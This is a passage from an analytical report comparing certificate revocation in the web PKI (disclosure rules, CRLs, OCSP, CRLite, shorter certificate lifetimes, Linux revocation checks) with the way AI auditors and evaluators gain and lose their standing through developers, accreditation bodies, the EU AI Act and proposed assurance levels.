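The recordings stop in August 2019, so they cannot show how often withdrawals fail now. The rules have become much stricter, especially about disclosure. Rudenberg believed in 2017 that Certinomis had missed a one-week deadline, but Mozilla later acknowledged that the deadline had not yet taken effect.

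CCADB (2026), the policy of a database that several root stores share, now gives a CA seven days to disclose a new cross-sign and seven days to report a revocation. The CA being signed may not start issuing publicly trusted certificates until the cross-sign is disclosed. The cross-sign must be listed under the CA that signed, and that CA's auditors must cover it too. Under these rules, Certinomis's deadline would have fallen in April 2017 rather than August.

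Mozilla has also removed exceptions to its disclosure rule. Since July 2022, CAs have had to disclose name-constrained intermediates that can issue working website or email certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. In February 2026, Ben Wilson announced in *Removal of 'non-disclosable intermediate certificates' language from Mozilla CA Wiki* that Mozilla had deleted a passage suggesting that some intermediates might be exempt.

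Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced a new version of the root store policy, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires a CA to disclose every certificate that it has issued for another CA's key and that leads to a trusted root, including revoked ones that have not yet expired. If the issuers have complied, someone trying to cut off a CA can look up most of the certificates that need revoking.

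A CA must now also notify Mozilla before it changes ownership. If Mozilla thinks the change adds risk, there must be a public discussion about whether to keep the CA's certificates. Mozilla also stops trusting a root for websites once the root's key is more than 15 years old, which limits how long a forgotten path to that root can stay valid in Firefox.

Google goes further and requires a CA in Chrome's root store to get its express consent before issuing a certificate that would extend Chrome's trust to another organisation's CA. The CA must notify Google at least three weeks in advance. In 2017 Gervase Markham of Mozilla proposed a ban on cross-signing any CA under sanction. Google's rule does not ban such cross-signing, but it lets Google refuse a case like StartCom's before the certificate is issued.

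Even so, the rule failed in a case that SECOM, a Japanese CA, described in an August 2026 incident report. SECOM had a new root that Chrome did not yet trust, and another company, Japan Registry Services, ran two CAs below it. In December 2024, SECOM asked Google about its plan to cross-sign the new root from an older one that Chrome trusted. Google understood that SECOM owned both roots and replied that no approval was needed. SECOM did not mention the two CAs. When it issued the cross-sign in April 2025, Chrome began to trust both CAs, and Google did not raise the matter for 16 months.

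In that time the two CAs issued 53,962 website certificates. SECOM found nothing wrong with them, and Google had already approved other CAs run by Japan Registry Services, so the practical risk was probably low. But the parties had followed part of the procedure and still missed the result, because SECOM's staff had checked only the new certificate's issuer and subject and had not traced which CAs lay below it. SECOM now requires staff to trace those CAs before it signs, and has told them to treat a new CA certificate as a change to the whole graph.

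## Why much software misses a revocation, and what has been repaired

Even if issuers revoke every certificate a bad CA holds, a program that never checks for revocations will still accept websites whose certificates chain to that CA. In 2020, Hiller and colleagues reported that most applications did not check for them, especially for CA certificates. Browsers have improved a lot since then. Other programs, particularly on Linux, only began to catch up in 2026, and so far mostly for leaf certificates.

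### Ways to learn of a revocation

The oldest way to check for revocation is the certificate revocation list (CRL), the CA's signed list of revoked serial numbers. A certificate can include the address of the list that covers it. In the Let's Encrypt example, software could use a stored copy of the list for nine days, but the period can be much longer for lists that cover intermediate certificates.

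Netcraft's *How certificate revocation (doesn't) work in practice* describes how the security company RSA revoked an intermediate certificate that McAfee's online store depended on in 2013. More than a week later the store was still using it, and nobody seemed to have noticed. Browsers could keep the relevant revocation list for up to six months, so a regular customer's browser might have accepted the certificate even if it did check. The rules then allowed revocation lists for intermediates to last 12 months, but lists for leaf certificates only ten days. The limit for intermediates should have been the shorter one, because a thief with an intermediate's key can sign a certificate for any website.

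CRLs are also bulky. Mozilla's *CRLite*, an account of Firefox's newest checking system, counts about 3,000 active lists totaling 300 MB. The Let's Encrypt list that APNIC examined had 1,562 entries, and a browser would have had to download all of them to check one certificate. Few browser makers were willing to make users wait for that.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets software check a single certificate. The software sends the certificate's serial number to the CA, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer may be out of date, because the CA generally takes it from its current revocation list and software can store it. One answer in APNIC's account was valid for seven days. "Good" means only that the CA has not revoked a certificate with that number, so the CA may return it for a certificate it never issued.

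OCSP has a privacy problem too, because each query reveals to the CA which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. The queries are usually unencrypted, so anyone on the route can read them. They also slow the connection, by a median of about 100 milliseconds in Mozilla's measurements.

With stapling, the website fetches the signed OCSP answer and sends it to visitors along with its certificate. The CA no longer learns who is visiting, and the browser doesn't need a second connection. But an attacker who impersonates the website with a stolen key can leave the answer out, and browsers can't treat a missing answer as a sign of attack because some honest websites don't staple. An option called Must-Staple was meant to solve this by adding an instruction to the certificate that browsers should reject it if it arrives without an OCSP answer. Very few of Let's Encrypt's customers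 asked for the option. In a forum discussion, *Is there a CRL push infrastructure for Linux*, one contributor reported that Chrome on Android, Edge on Windows and Safari on an iPad all ignored the instruction. This was only one person's test, but it suggests that Must-Staple gave less protection than its name implied.

Browser makers also compile their own lists and send them to users with other updates. Mozilla has used OneCRL for revoked CA certificates since 2015. Google's CRLSets cover some CA certificates and a selection of leaf certificates. The browser checks its own copy of the list, so it does not wait for a response or reveal anything to the CA. However, the list may be incomplete. Mozilla estimates that recent CRLSets contain about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. APNIC found only 1,081 with a public tool, but was not sure that the tool showed the list Chrome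 uses.

| Method | Who publishes the status | Who fetches it | How old it may be | What usually happens if none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | The CA | The relying party's software | Nine days in the Let's Encrypt example; up to 12 months for intermediates under the 2013 rules | The software accepts the certificate |
| OCSP | The CA | The relying party's software | Seven days in APNIC's example | The software accepts the certificate |
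| Stapling | The CA | The website | The same as for OCSP | The software accepts the certificate, sometimes even with Must-Staple |
| OneCRL and CRLSets | The browser maker | The browser | The time since the last update, normally a day for CRLSets | The browser uses its previous copy |

### Failing open and failing closed

Software that cannot get an answer can either refuse the connection, which engineers call failing closed, or go ahead, which they call failing open. Failing closed is safer against a stolen key, but if a CA's OCSP server breaks down, every website with a certificate from that CA becomes unreachable. An attacker could cause this by flooding that one server with traffic.

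Most browsers that checked therefore failed open. But someone impersonating a website can often interfere with the victim's network traffic, and if they block the OCSP query, the browser accepts the revoked certificate. Adam Langley, a Google engineer whom APNIC quotes, concluded that online checking slowed people down without stopping attacks. Chrome largely stopped doing online checks in 2012.

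Langley's argument is strong for this kind of attacker, but a check that fails open can still help when nobody is blocking it, for example if a CA issued a certificate by mistake. Relatively few people had that protection, though. APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022) describes an experiment that directed browsers to a website with a revoked certificate. Of about 16.5 million tests over five days in March 2022, 21% showed OCSP checking.

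Software can fail open without any attacker. In the McAfee case, Netcraft turned on Chrome's optional revocation checks on Linux. Chrome requested RSA's revocation list but could not read its format, so it loaded the store anyway. Internet Explorer and Opera blocked the store.

### Programs outside the browser

Many programs make encrypted connections without a browser, for example to download updates or send records to another company's server. Many of them rely on OpenSSL, a free library that handles the encryption and checks certificates. *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by default OpenSSL checks the certificate chain but not whether any certificate in it has been revoked.

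OpenSSL includes tools for checking a CRL or an OCSP response, but Alden (2025) explains in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure* that many programs don't use them. A developer who wanted to would have to decide which lists to download, keep them current and choose what to do when a download failed. It makes little sense for every small program to do this separately.

Windows and macOS handle revocation centrally. Curl, a common tool for fetching data from web addresses, rejects a revoked certificate on Windows without any special settings, according to a contributor to the *Is there a CRL push infrastructure for Linux* discussion. Linux had no such shared service. Ellie Kanning, a Linux user worried about the problem, asked three projects, including OpenSSL, to consider one. Alden reports that none of them thought it was their responsibility.

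Programs written in languages such as Go and Java have had a similar difficulty. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026) says that language runtimes, the software such programs run on, have historically lacked a consistent way to check for revocation on Linux. These programs normally use their own language's code for encrypted connections, so improving OpenSSL does not automatically help them.

Many Linux programs also copy Mozilla's root store without its extra restrictions, as in the DigiNotar case, although Mozilla has repeatedly warned that this is insecure.

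### How long the exposure lasts

Let *R* be the time from a certificate's revocation to its expiry. Software that never checks for revocation is exposed for the whole of *R*. Software that checks is exposed for at most *p* + *r*, or for *R* if that is shorter, where *p* is the time before the revocation appears in the data it downloads and *r* is the time between downloads. This limit assumes the downloads succeed and the data covers the certificate.

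APNIC tested revocation with a real certificate from Let's Encrypt. It revoked the certificate at 07:28 on 21 April 2026, a few hours after receiving it. The certificate was due to expire early on 20 July, so *R* was just under 90 days. A program that had stored the CA's list shortly before the revocation could have relied on that copy for about nine days. If the revocation took 12 hours to reach a browser maker's data and the browser downloaded that data every 12 hours, the browser could accept the revoked certificate for at most one day.

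Suppose that one in five visitors to a website uses software that never checks and the rest are exposed for one day. The average exposure would be:

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 1 = 18.8 days

Halving the exposure of the software that checks would reduce the average only to 18.4 days. Issuing the certificate for 45 days rather than 90 would reduce it to 9.8, and getting half of the non-checkers to check would reduce it to 9.9. Faster updates therefore do little for the average while a sizeable group never checks, though they still matter to the people who receive them. The average can also be misleading, since an attacker may be able to target victims whose software does not check.

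A purchasing office that files an AI auditor's certificate and never checks it again would miss a revocation, just as software does when it never checks for one. This is one argument for making such certificates expire quickly.

All of these figures are measured from the moment of revocation, but the danger starts when someone steals the key or the CA makes its mistake, possibly much earlier. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers, sets common rules for certificates, which require CAs to revoke within 24 hours in some circumstances. But the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) concedes that revocations do not consistently happen on time, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected.

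### CRLite in Firefox

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in 2025, starting with Firefox 137. CRLite is designed to give each browser a complete set of revocations in a file small enough to download regularly.

CRLite compresses the set of revoked certificates with filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. The first filter never misses a revoked certificate, but it wrongly flags some good ones. Public logs list the certificates that CAs have issued, so Mozilla can work out in advance which good certificates the first filter would flag. A second filter then separates them from the revoked ones. The browser runs the whole test on the user's computer.

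Firefox users download about 300 kB of CRLite data a day on average, as a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. That is half the size of Chrome's CRLSets, although CRLite covers every revocation in the logs. Firefox updates the data every 12 hours, twice as often as Chrome updates CRLSets. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

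Completeness matters because it is hard to tell which revocations are urgent. Roughly half have no stated reason, and Mozilla suspects that some of these were made because of security problems that the certificate's owner did not want to draw attention to. A selective list could easily leave those out.

APNIC's test doesn't fit this account well. Firefox 148 still accepted the revoked certificate 48 hours after the revocation, as did Chrome and Safari. Firefox may have missed the revocation because the certificate was new. CRLite can only check certificates that were already in the logs when Mozilla built the filter, and this one was two days old. Nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation, and a single certificate is little evidence of how often Firefox misses others. But the delay is probably longer than a day for some new certificates.

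In APNIC's 2022 tests, neither Firefox nor Chrome on Android made OCSP checks. Mozilla has since prepared CRLite for Firefox on Android, which should help.

### The retreat from OCSP

In 2023, the CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional for CAs and made CRLs compulsory again. Let's Encrypt had started publishing CRLs the year before. It stopped accepting requests for Must-Staple certificates in May 2025 and turned off its OCSP service on 6 August. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown. Let's Encrypt did not deliberately keep records of who visited which website, but it could have kept some by accident, or a government could have forced it to collect them. The service also became expensive to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak.

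Google's CA postponed a similar change until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). Firefox 142 stopped using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the most basic kind.

The retreat from OCSP removed a leaky and unreliable check. This was presumably an improvement for Firefox users, since CRLite replaced what they lost. But Linux programs that had checked revocation through OCSP now had to find and maintain CRLs themselves, with still no shared service to do it, and for a while some software had no replacement.

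### Shorter lives for website certificates

Expiry works even in software that never checks for revocation, because the software can check the date on its own. The CA/Browser Forum gave this as one argument for shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025, 25 CAs voted for a timetable of reductions, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

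Helme gives the dates, and the table below uses them to estimate the effect on software that never checks for revocation. The estimates assume that CAs issue certificates for the longest time allowed and that a revocation is equally likely at any point in a certificate's life.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure after a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
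| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Let's Encrypt's certificates already lasted less than this, at 90 days, and it is moving its default to 45. It also offers certificates that last 160 hours, which would cut the average exposure to a little over three days. These were in a limited trial in August 2025, and Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* later announced that anyone could request them. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many website owners have not fully automated their renewals.

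APNIC doubts that the reductions will help much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours, which makes a 45-day certificate practically as bad as a 90-day one. This is a fair objection to the claim that shorter lifetimes stop attacks, although it also applies to CRLite's 12-hour updates. But a thief who can use a key for 90 days can presumably deceive more people than one who can use it for 45. Shorter lifetimes therefore do help programs that never check for revocation, even if 47 days is still a long time.

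Certificate lifetimes may fall further. Google plans to have a new format, Merkle Tree Certificates, in production by the end of 2027 as part of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, advises website owners to prepare for much shorter certificate lifetimes and to automate everything. If a website's certificate lasts only seven days, a CA can withdraw trust just by not renewing it, as Langley proposed about 15 years ago.

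### Revocation data for Linux

*Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* (December 2025) announced upki, a project to give Linux programs a shared source of revocation data. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, pays for the project, and the developers of rustls, another encryption library, are building it. The data comes from Mozilla's CRLite.

The plan was to offer a preview with Ubuntu 26.04 in April 2026 and install upki by default in version 26.10. A preview that included a modified OpenSSL was available by July, but when Canonical (2026) released Ubuntu 26.10 on 15 October, the built-in check covered only curl. Pogorelec reports that Ubuntu's developers tried the same curl command on both versions, and 26.04 connected to a site with a revoked certificate while 26.10 refused. The new version updates its revocation data every six hours. Until the first download finishes, the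 check fails open and curl behaves as it did before.

Canonical plans to add the check to OpenSSL in Ubuntu 27.04. More than 1,000 packages use OpenSSL directly, and most would gain the check without code changes. Programs that switch off or replace OpenSSL's usual verification will still need separate work. Upki has an interface for Go and other languages, but their developers would have to adopt it.

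### Repairs that do not reach CAs

Most of these repairs concern leaf certificates. Hiller and colleagues described CRLite as a way to revoke leaf certificates on a large scale, while Firefox uses OneCRL for CA certificates. The new lifetime limits apply to website certificates, and the curl check in Ubuntu 26.10 looks up the website's certificate, not the intermediates above it.

If a distrusted CA stops issuing, short leaf certificates limit the exposure, since under the 2029 rules its last website certificate would expire within 47 days. Short lifetimes don't stop someone who has stolen the CA's key, because the thief can issue a new certificate whenever the old one expires. A forged certificate may be missing from the public logs and the CA's records, so a list of revoked leaf certificates would not include it. Software has to reject the CA certificate itself. If it never checks whether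 that certificate has been revoked, the exposure can last until the certificate expires, which may take years.

In October 2026, a researcher found that the private keys behind eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, were so weak that others could work them out. One of the keys was the number 4. Anyone who knew it could have issued a certificate for any website. Firefox and Chrome blocked all eight certificates the same day, but most other programs kept trusting them until their operating system delivered a new root store.

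Canonical's *eMudhra CA compromise fixes available* explains that Ubuntu trusted eMudhra only indirectly, through two roots in its store that had cross-signed it. Canonical removed both roots, one of which it had already dropped from newer versions of Ubuntu. This closed the paths to eMudhra, but it also made Ubuntu reject any honest website that depended on either root. Canonical thought it unlikely that many people would notice. The browsers avoided this side effect because they could block the eight certificates individually.

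Ubuntu computers with automatic updates received the change within 24 hours of its release on 20 October. Pogorelec dates the discovery to 17 October, whereas Canonical says someone demonstrated the compromise on 20 October, so these computers were exposed for between one and four days after the discovery. Owners of Ubuntu 20.04 and older versions needed a subscription to get the fix, though the subscription is free for a few machines. Programs on computers that nobody updates may still trust eMudhra. upki would not solve this yet, since *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* mentions information about distrusted roots only as something the project could distribute in the longer term.

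## Who gives AI auditors and evaluators their standing

On the web, the few organisations that maintain root stores decide which CAs most people's software will accept. No organisation plays that role for AI auditors. An assessor may get its standing from the developer that hires it, an accreditation body or a government, and each can generally withdraw only the standing it gave.

### Evaluators that developers choose

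The shortest route starts with the company under examination:

Developer → evaluator → published findings → deployer

The developer picks an evaluator, negotiates a contract and gives it some access to a model. When it releases the model, the developer may describe the results in a system card, a public document about the model's abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and that developers sometimes don't name the evaluator. A deployer that doesn't know who did an evaluation can't check whether that evaluator has since lost its reputation.

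This route doesn't require anyone else to vouch for the evaluator. The evaluator relies on its reputation, which probably benefits from work for a well-known developer. But developers also have a reason to prefer lenient evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends baseline terms for these contracts. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay should not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator might still soften its findings in the hope of being hired again.

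Other kinds of auditors limit this risk by capping how much of their income comes from one client, typically at 10% or 15% of annual fees. That would be hard in AI because there are so few leading developers. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six developers would get 16.7% from each. It would need at least seven clients to stay under the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other work.

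In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Krywko reports some scepticism about the proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to talk to a company's staff because documents alone are not enough. But he worries that auditors who work in the company's offices will make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, expects decisions about what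 to remove to be political and commercial. Even if both worries proved unfounded, Anthropic would presumably still choose the evaluators.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same route and adds a public promise. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of the six AI companies that have since agreed to hire external auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement.

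The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It also had no deadlines until December, when the White House published dates that it had agreed with the six companies. Stan lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
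| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. This may do no harm if the auditors start slowly, but it makes it harder for a company to know what expertise to hire. The auditors will report to the board committee, so a deployer may see only what the company decides to release.

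The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one auditor might agree to a narrow scope or assess controls it had helped to design.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the accord required auditors to have formal qualifications. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules. Its summary openly lists a commercial benefit, which is that careful auditors would not have to compete with careless ones.

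The criticism still seems correct. Krywko, who does not sell audits, also reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. The firms' interest matters more in judging the remedy. Rules that favoured firms with experience of financial or security audits could exclude small technical groups that know more about how models behave. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary, and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

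### Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001

Accreditation adds a body between the assessor and the market. For ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI, the route is:

Accreditation body → certifier → certified company → deployer

The company still chooses and pays the certifier, but it must choose an accredited one if its customers insist on an accredited certificate. According to Sartoretto, the first certifier that Canada accredited was MHM Advisory. A Canadian buyer who has never heard of the firm can at least see that the Standards Council of Canada has examined it.

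Accreditation bodies examine certifiers against two main standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all certifiers of management systems, whether for AI or for food safety. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, which ISO (2025) says are needed because AI raises special difficulties over ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. This second standard has sections on conflicts of interest, the technical competence of the certifier's staff, how long an audit should take, and suspending or withdrawing a client's certificate. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 and one of ANAB's own rules among the documents ANAB uses.

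ISO published these requirements, as ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) gives the programme's start date as 17 February, five months earlier. Two certifiers with the same kind of accreditation may therefore have first earned it under different rules. Accreditation bodies have presumably since held the early certifiers to the new requirements, but a buyer could not tell from the certificate alone whether they had.

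### Recognition in other countries

A deployer in one country can rely on an accreditation body in another because of the international agreement run by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand. It replaced two older bodies, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and a similar organisation for laboratories.

According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), accreditation bodies evaluate one another against a shared standard, with support from regional groups. Bodies that pass can join an agreement whose members are supposed to accept the results of one another's accreditations. The new organisation does not accredit certifiers itself. The arrangement works a little like a bridge CA, since each body needs to join only one agreement. Evaluators may hesitate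 to be harsh, however, because their peers will later evaluate them.

IAF's *MLA Member List* (2025) describes two levels of recognition under the old agreement, whose scopes the new one takes over. At the broader level, two certificates are "equally reliable" because the certifiers meet the same general standard. At the narrower level, they are "equivalent" because the certified organisations also meet the same standard. An accreditation body can have the broader recognition without the narrower one.

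Recognition for a specific standard can take a long time. IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that UKAS, ANAB and many other accreditation bodies gained recognition for the 2016 version of an anti-bribery standard between the 2024 and 2025 general assemblies. ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023. Because an accreditation body's signature on the agreement doesn't alone show that its recognition extends to ISO/IEC 42001, a buyer with a foreign AI certificate should check whether the agreement covers that standard and whether the body has joined for it.

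The marks on certificates are also changing. According to UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), certifiers can keep using the old marks for now and will then move to a new one, so for a while buyers will see different marks that stand for the same recognition.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

In the EU, an assessor can get its authority from the law:

Member state → notified body → certificate for an AI system → deployer anywhere in the EU

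Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an assessor applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. It can submit an accreditation certificate as evidence of its competence, or other documents if it is not accredited. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited and two months if it is not. If none of them objects, the assessor can then work as a notified body, and its certificates count throughout the EU.

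So the other member states get a chance to object before they have to accept the assessor, which is more than most buyers get under the international agreements. But the shorter deadline for accredited assessors means that the state may rely heavily on the accreditation body's decision. If the accreditation body made a mistake, the notifying authority could easily repeat it, and a buyer who saw both approvals might think that two organisations had checked independently.

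Notified bodies have a fairly narrow role. The Act treats AI used in hiring or credit scoring as high-risk, for example, but lets the provider assess its own system. Some biometric systems need a notified body, as do AI systems in products that already required one, such as many medical devices. The hospital group's diagnostic assistant might well be in this last group. If so, its supplier could need a notified body's certificate for the product, and might also have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI. The same company could issue both, getting its authority from a government for the first and from an accreditation body for the second.

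### Approval by US states

US states could become a further source of standing. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models:

State attorney general → private verifier → certified model → courts and deployers

Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general could also have revoked a verifier's approval. Courts would have been among the relying parties, so a verifier's loss of approval could have had consequences that purchasing offices could not ignore.

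The danger is that developers would look for the verifier that offered legal protection most cheaply. Brundage and colleagues take no general position on such protections, but they warn that granting a broad one in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a model and the developer could not have prevented it even by following best practice.

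California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law, require large developers to have safety policies and disclose information about them, but do not set up a licence for outside verifiers.

### A profession of frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues want to replace the improvised arrangements for the most capable AI systems with something closer to financial auditing. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit.

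| Level | Time and access | Who would do it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and a little internal information | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to systems | One or more accredited organisations | $1 million or more |
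| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any area | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks designed to detect deliberate deception | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As of January 2026, they did not think the two highest levels were feasible yet.

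They also propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier and extra credentials in areas such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality controls. An oversight body above them would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke credentials, and could fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

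Governments would have the final say on the body's standards. Several of them could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The body would be the closest thing in AI auditing to a shared root store. But it would need new laws to have real force, and until then, under the paper's proposal, it would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

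Even this plan would leave ways around a withdrawal. Accreditation first appears at AAL-2, so an organisation that lost it could apparently continue with AAL-1 audits. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation take limited parts in an audit, which makes sense while experts are scarce. They acknowledge that a subcontractor could evade conflict-of-interest rules by doing the real work while a lead auditor acts as a front. An expelled auditor could come back in the same way, much as StartCom came back through Certinomis. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, as the paper suggests, would at least give them something to lose.

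Several contributors to the paper work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for AI. Their employers could benefit from more auditing, just as Schellman could. But the proposals would also restrict auditors, for example by limiting consulting work and requiring waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies.

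### Who can withdraw what

The different routes give different parties the power to act against an assessor.

| Party | What it can withdraw | What it ordinarily cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its contract, its endorsement and access to its models | Accreditation, government designation or another developer's contract |
| Assessor | Its own attestations | Another assessor's attestations |
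| Accreditation body | Accreditation it granted | Accreditation from another body |
| EU member state | Its designation of a notified body | Another member state's designation |
| European Commission | A notified body's designation, if the member state fails to act | Accreditation |
| Deployer, buyer or insurer | Its own acceptance | Anyone else's acceptance |

The Commission has the widest reach in the table. It can investigate a notified body and ask the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation for the whole EU. Article 36 of the Act covers what happens to certificates the body has already issued.

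A developer's formal powers are much narrower. If OpenAI concluded that an evaluator had leaked confidential data, it could end the contract, close the evaluator's accounts and announce that it no longer vouched for the evaluator's reports. It could also complain to any body that had accredited the evaluator. But that body would make its own decision, and Google could continue to use the evaluator.

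In practice a developer may have more power than this, since an evaluator that loses one of its six main clients may have to dismiss staff or close. The other developers may also drop the evaluator, whether it was careless or too thorough. Developers can therefore do a good deal of damage even without a formal power to revoke an evaluator's standing.

An accreditation body also cannot make a developer dismiss its auditor. Under the accord, a company could apparently hire an assessor that had lost its accreditation the week before and still meet the December deadline.

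### Do buyers rely on recognition from elsewhere?

UKAS describes the principle of international recognition as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". If buyers always followed it, a certifier would need only one accreditation. BSI has three for ISO/IEC 42001, and it said the latest, from ANAB, would help it serve organisations better in the United States and elsewhere. Some American customers may therefore prefer an American accreditation body, or BSI may think they do. BSI may also have wanted the publicity, or a backup in case one of the other bodies withdrew.

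A buyer who accepts only one accreditation body is easier to protect. If a hospital group accepted only UKAS accreditation, an auditor's certificate would no longer meet its requirements once UKAS withdrew the auditor's accreditation, even if ANAB still recognised the auditor, though the group would still have to notice the withdrawal.

Insurers have a stronger reason to examine audits closely, since a bad audit can cost them money. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are trying to exclude AI harm from their policies, while others are starting to cover it. AIUC has proposed a standard that would let insurers give better terms to businesses that use audited models. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer a joint product that combines an established type of security report with AIUC's certification, with technical tests repeated every quarter.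 Insurers that use such a standard may care less about who accredited an auditor elsewhere. These examples don't show how often insurers change their prices because of an audit.

The evidence on ordinary deployers is weaker still. Desai argues that executives who buy AI need to know who assessed it, what the assessor examined and what it left out, but gives no figures on how many ask. The accreditation bodies' statements describe how recognition is meant to work, and come from organisations with an interest in its success. For AI, the equivalent of Hiller and colleagues' counts would be the share of buyers who accept a certificate because of a foreign body's recognition, and the share who check it again later.

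Governments may make part of this question irrelevant. IAF advises regulators to prepare to cite the new international agreement in their laws and regulations. If a public tender accepted accreditation from any member of the agreement, a purchasing officer who knew that one member had withdrawn a certifier's accreditation might still have to accept its certificate, as long as another member recognised the certifier.

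## What happens to existing certificates when an assessor loses its standing

The certificates an AI assessor has issued usually stay valid for a while after it loses its standing. The EU AI Act sets conditions and deadlines for this. Outside the Act, a lot depends on the accreditation body's rules and on whether authorities in other countries follow it.

### Losing a designation under the EU AI Act

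Article 36 of the Act, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 36*, covers notified bodies, the assessors that member states designate. The authority that designated a body must investigate without delay if it has good reason to think the body no longer meets the Act's requirements or is neglecting its obligations. The body has a right to hear the objections and reply. If the authority confirms the problem, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is, and immediately tell the European Commission and the other member states.

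The notified body then has 10 days to tell the providers concerned, the companies that put the AI systems on the market. The authority must make sure someone keeps the body's files and that authorities in other countries can see them. This would matter most if the body went bankrupt, since someone else would have to work out which of its certificates to trust.

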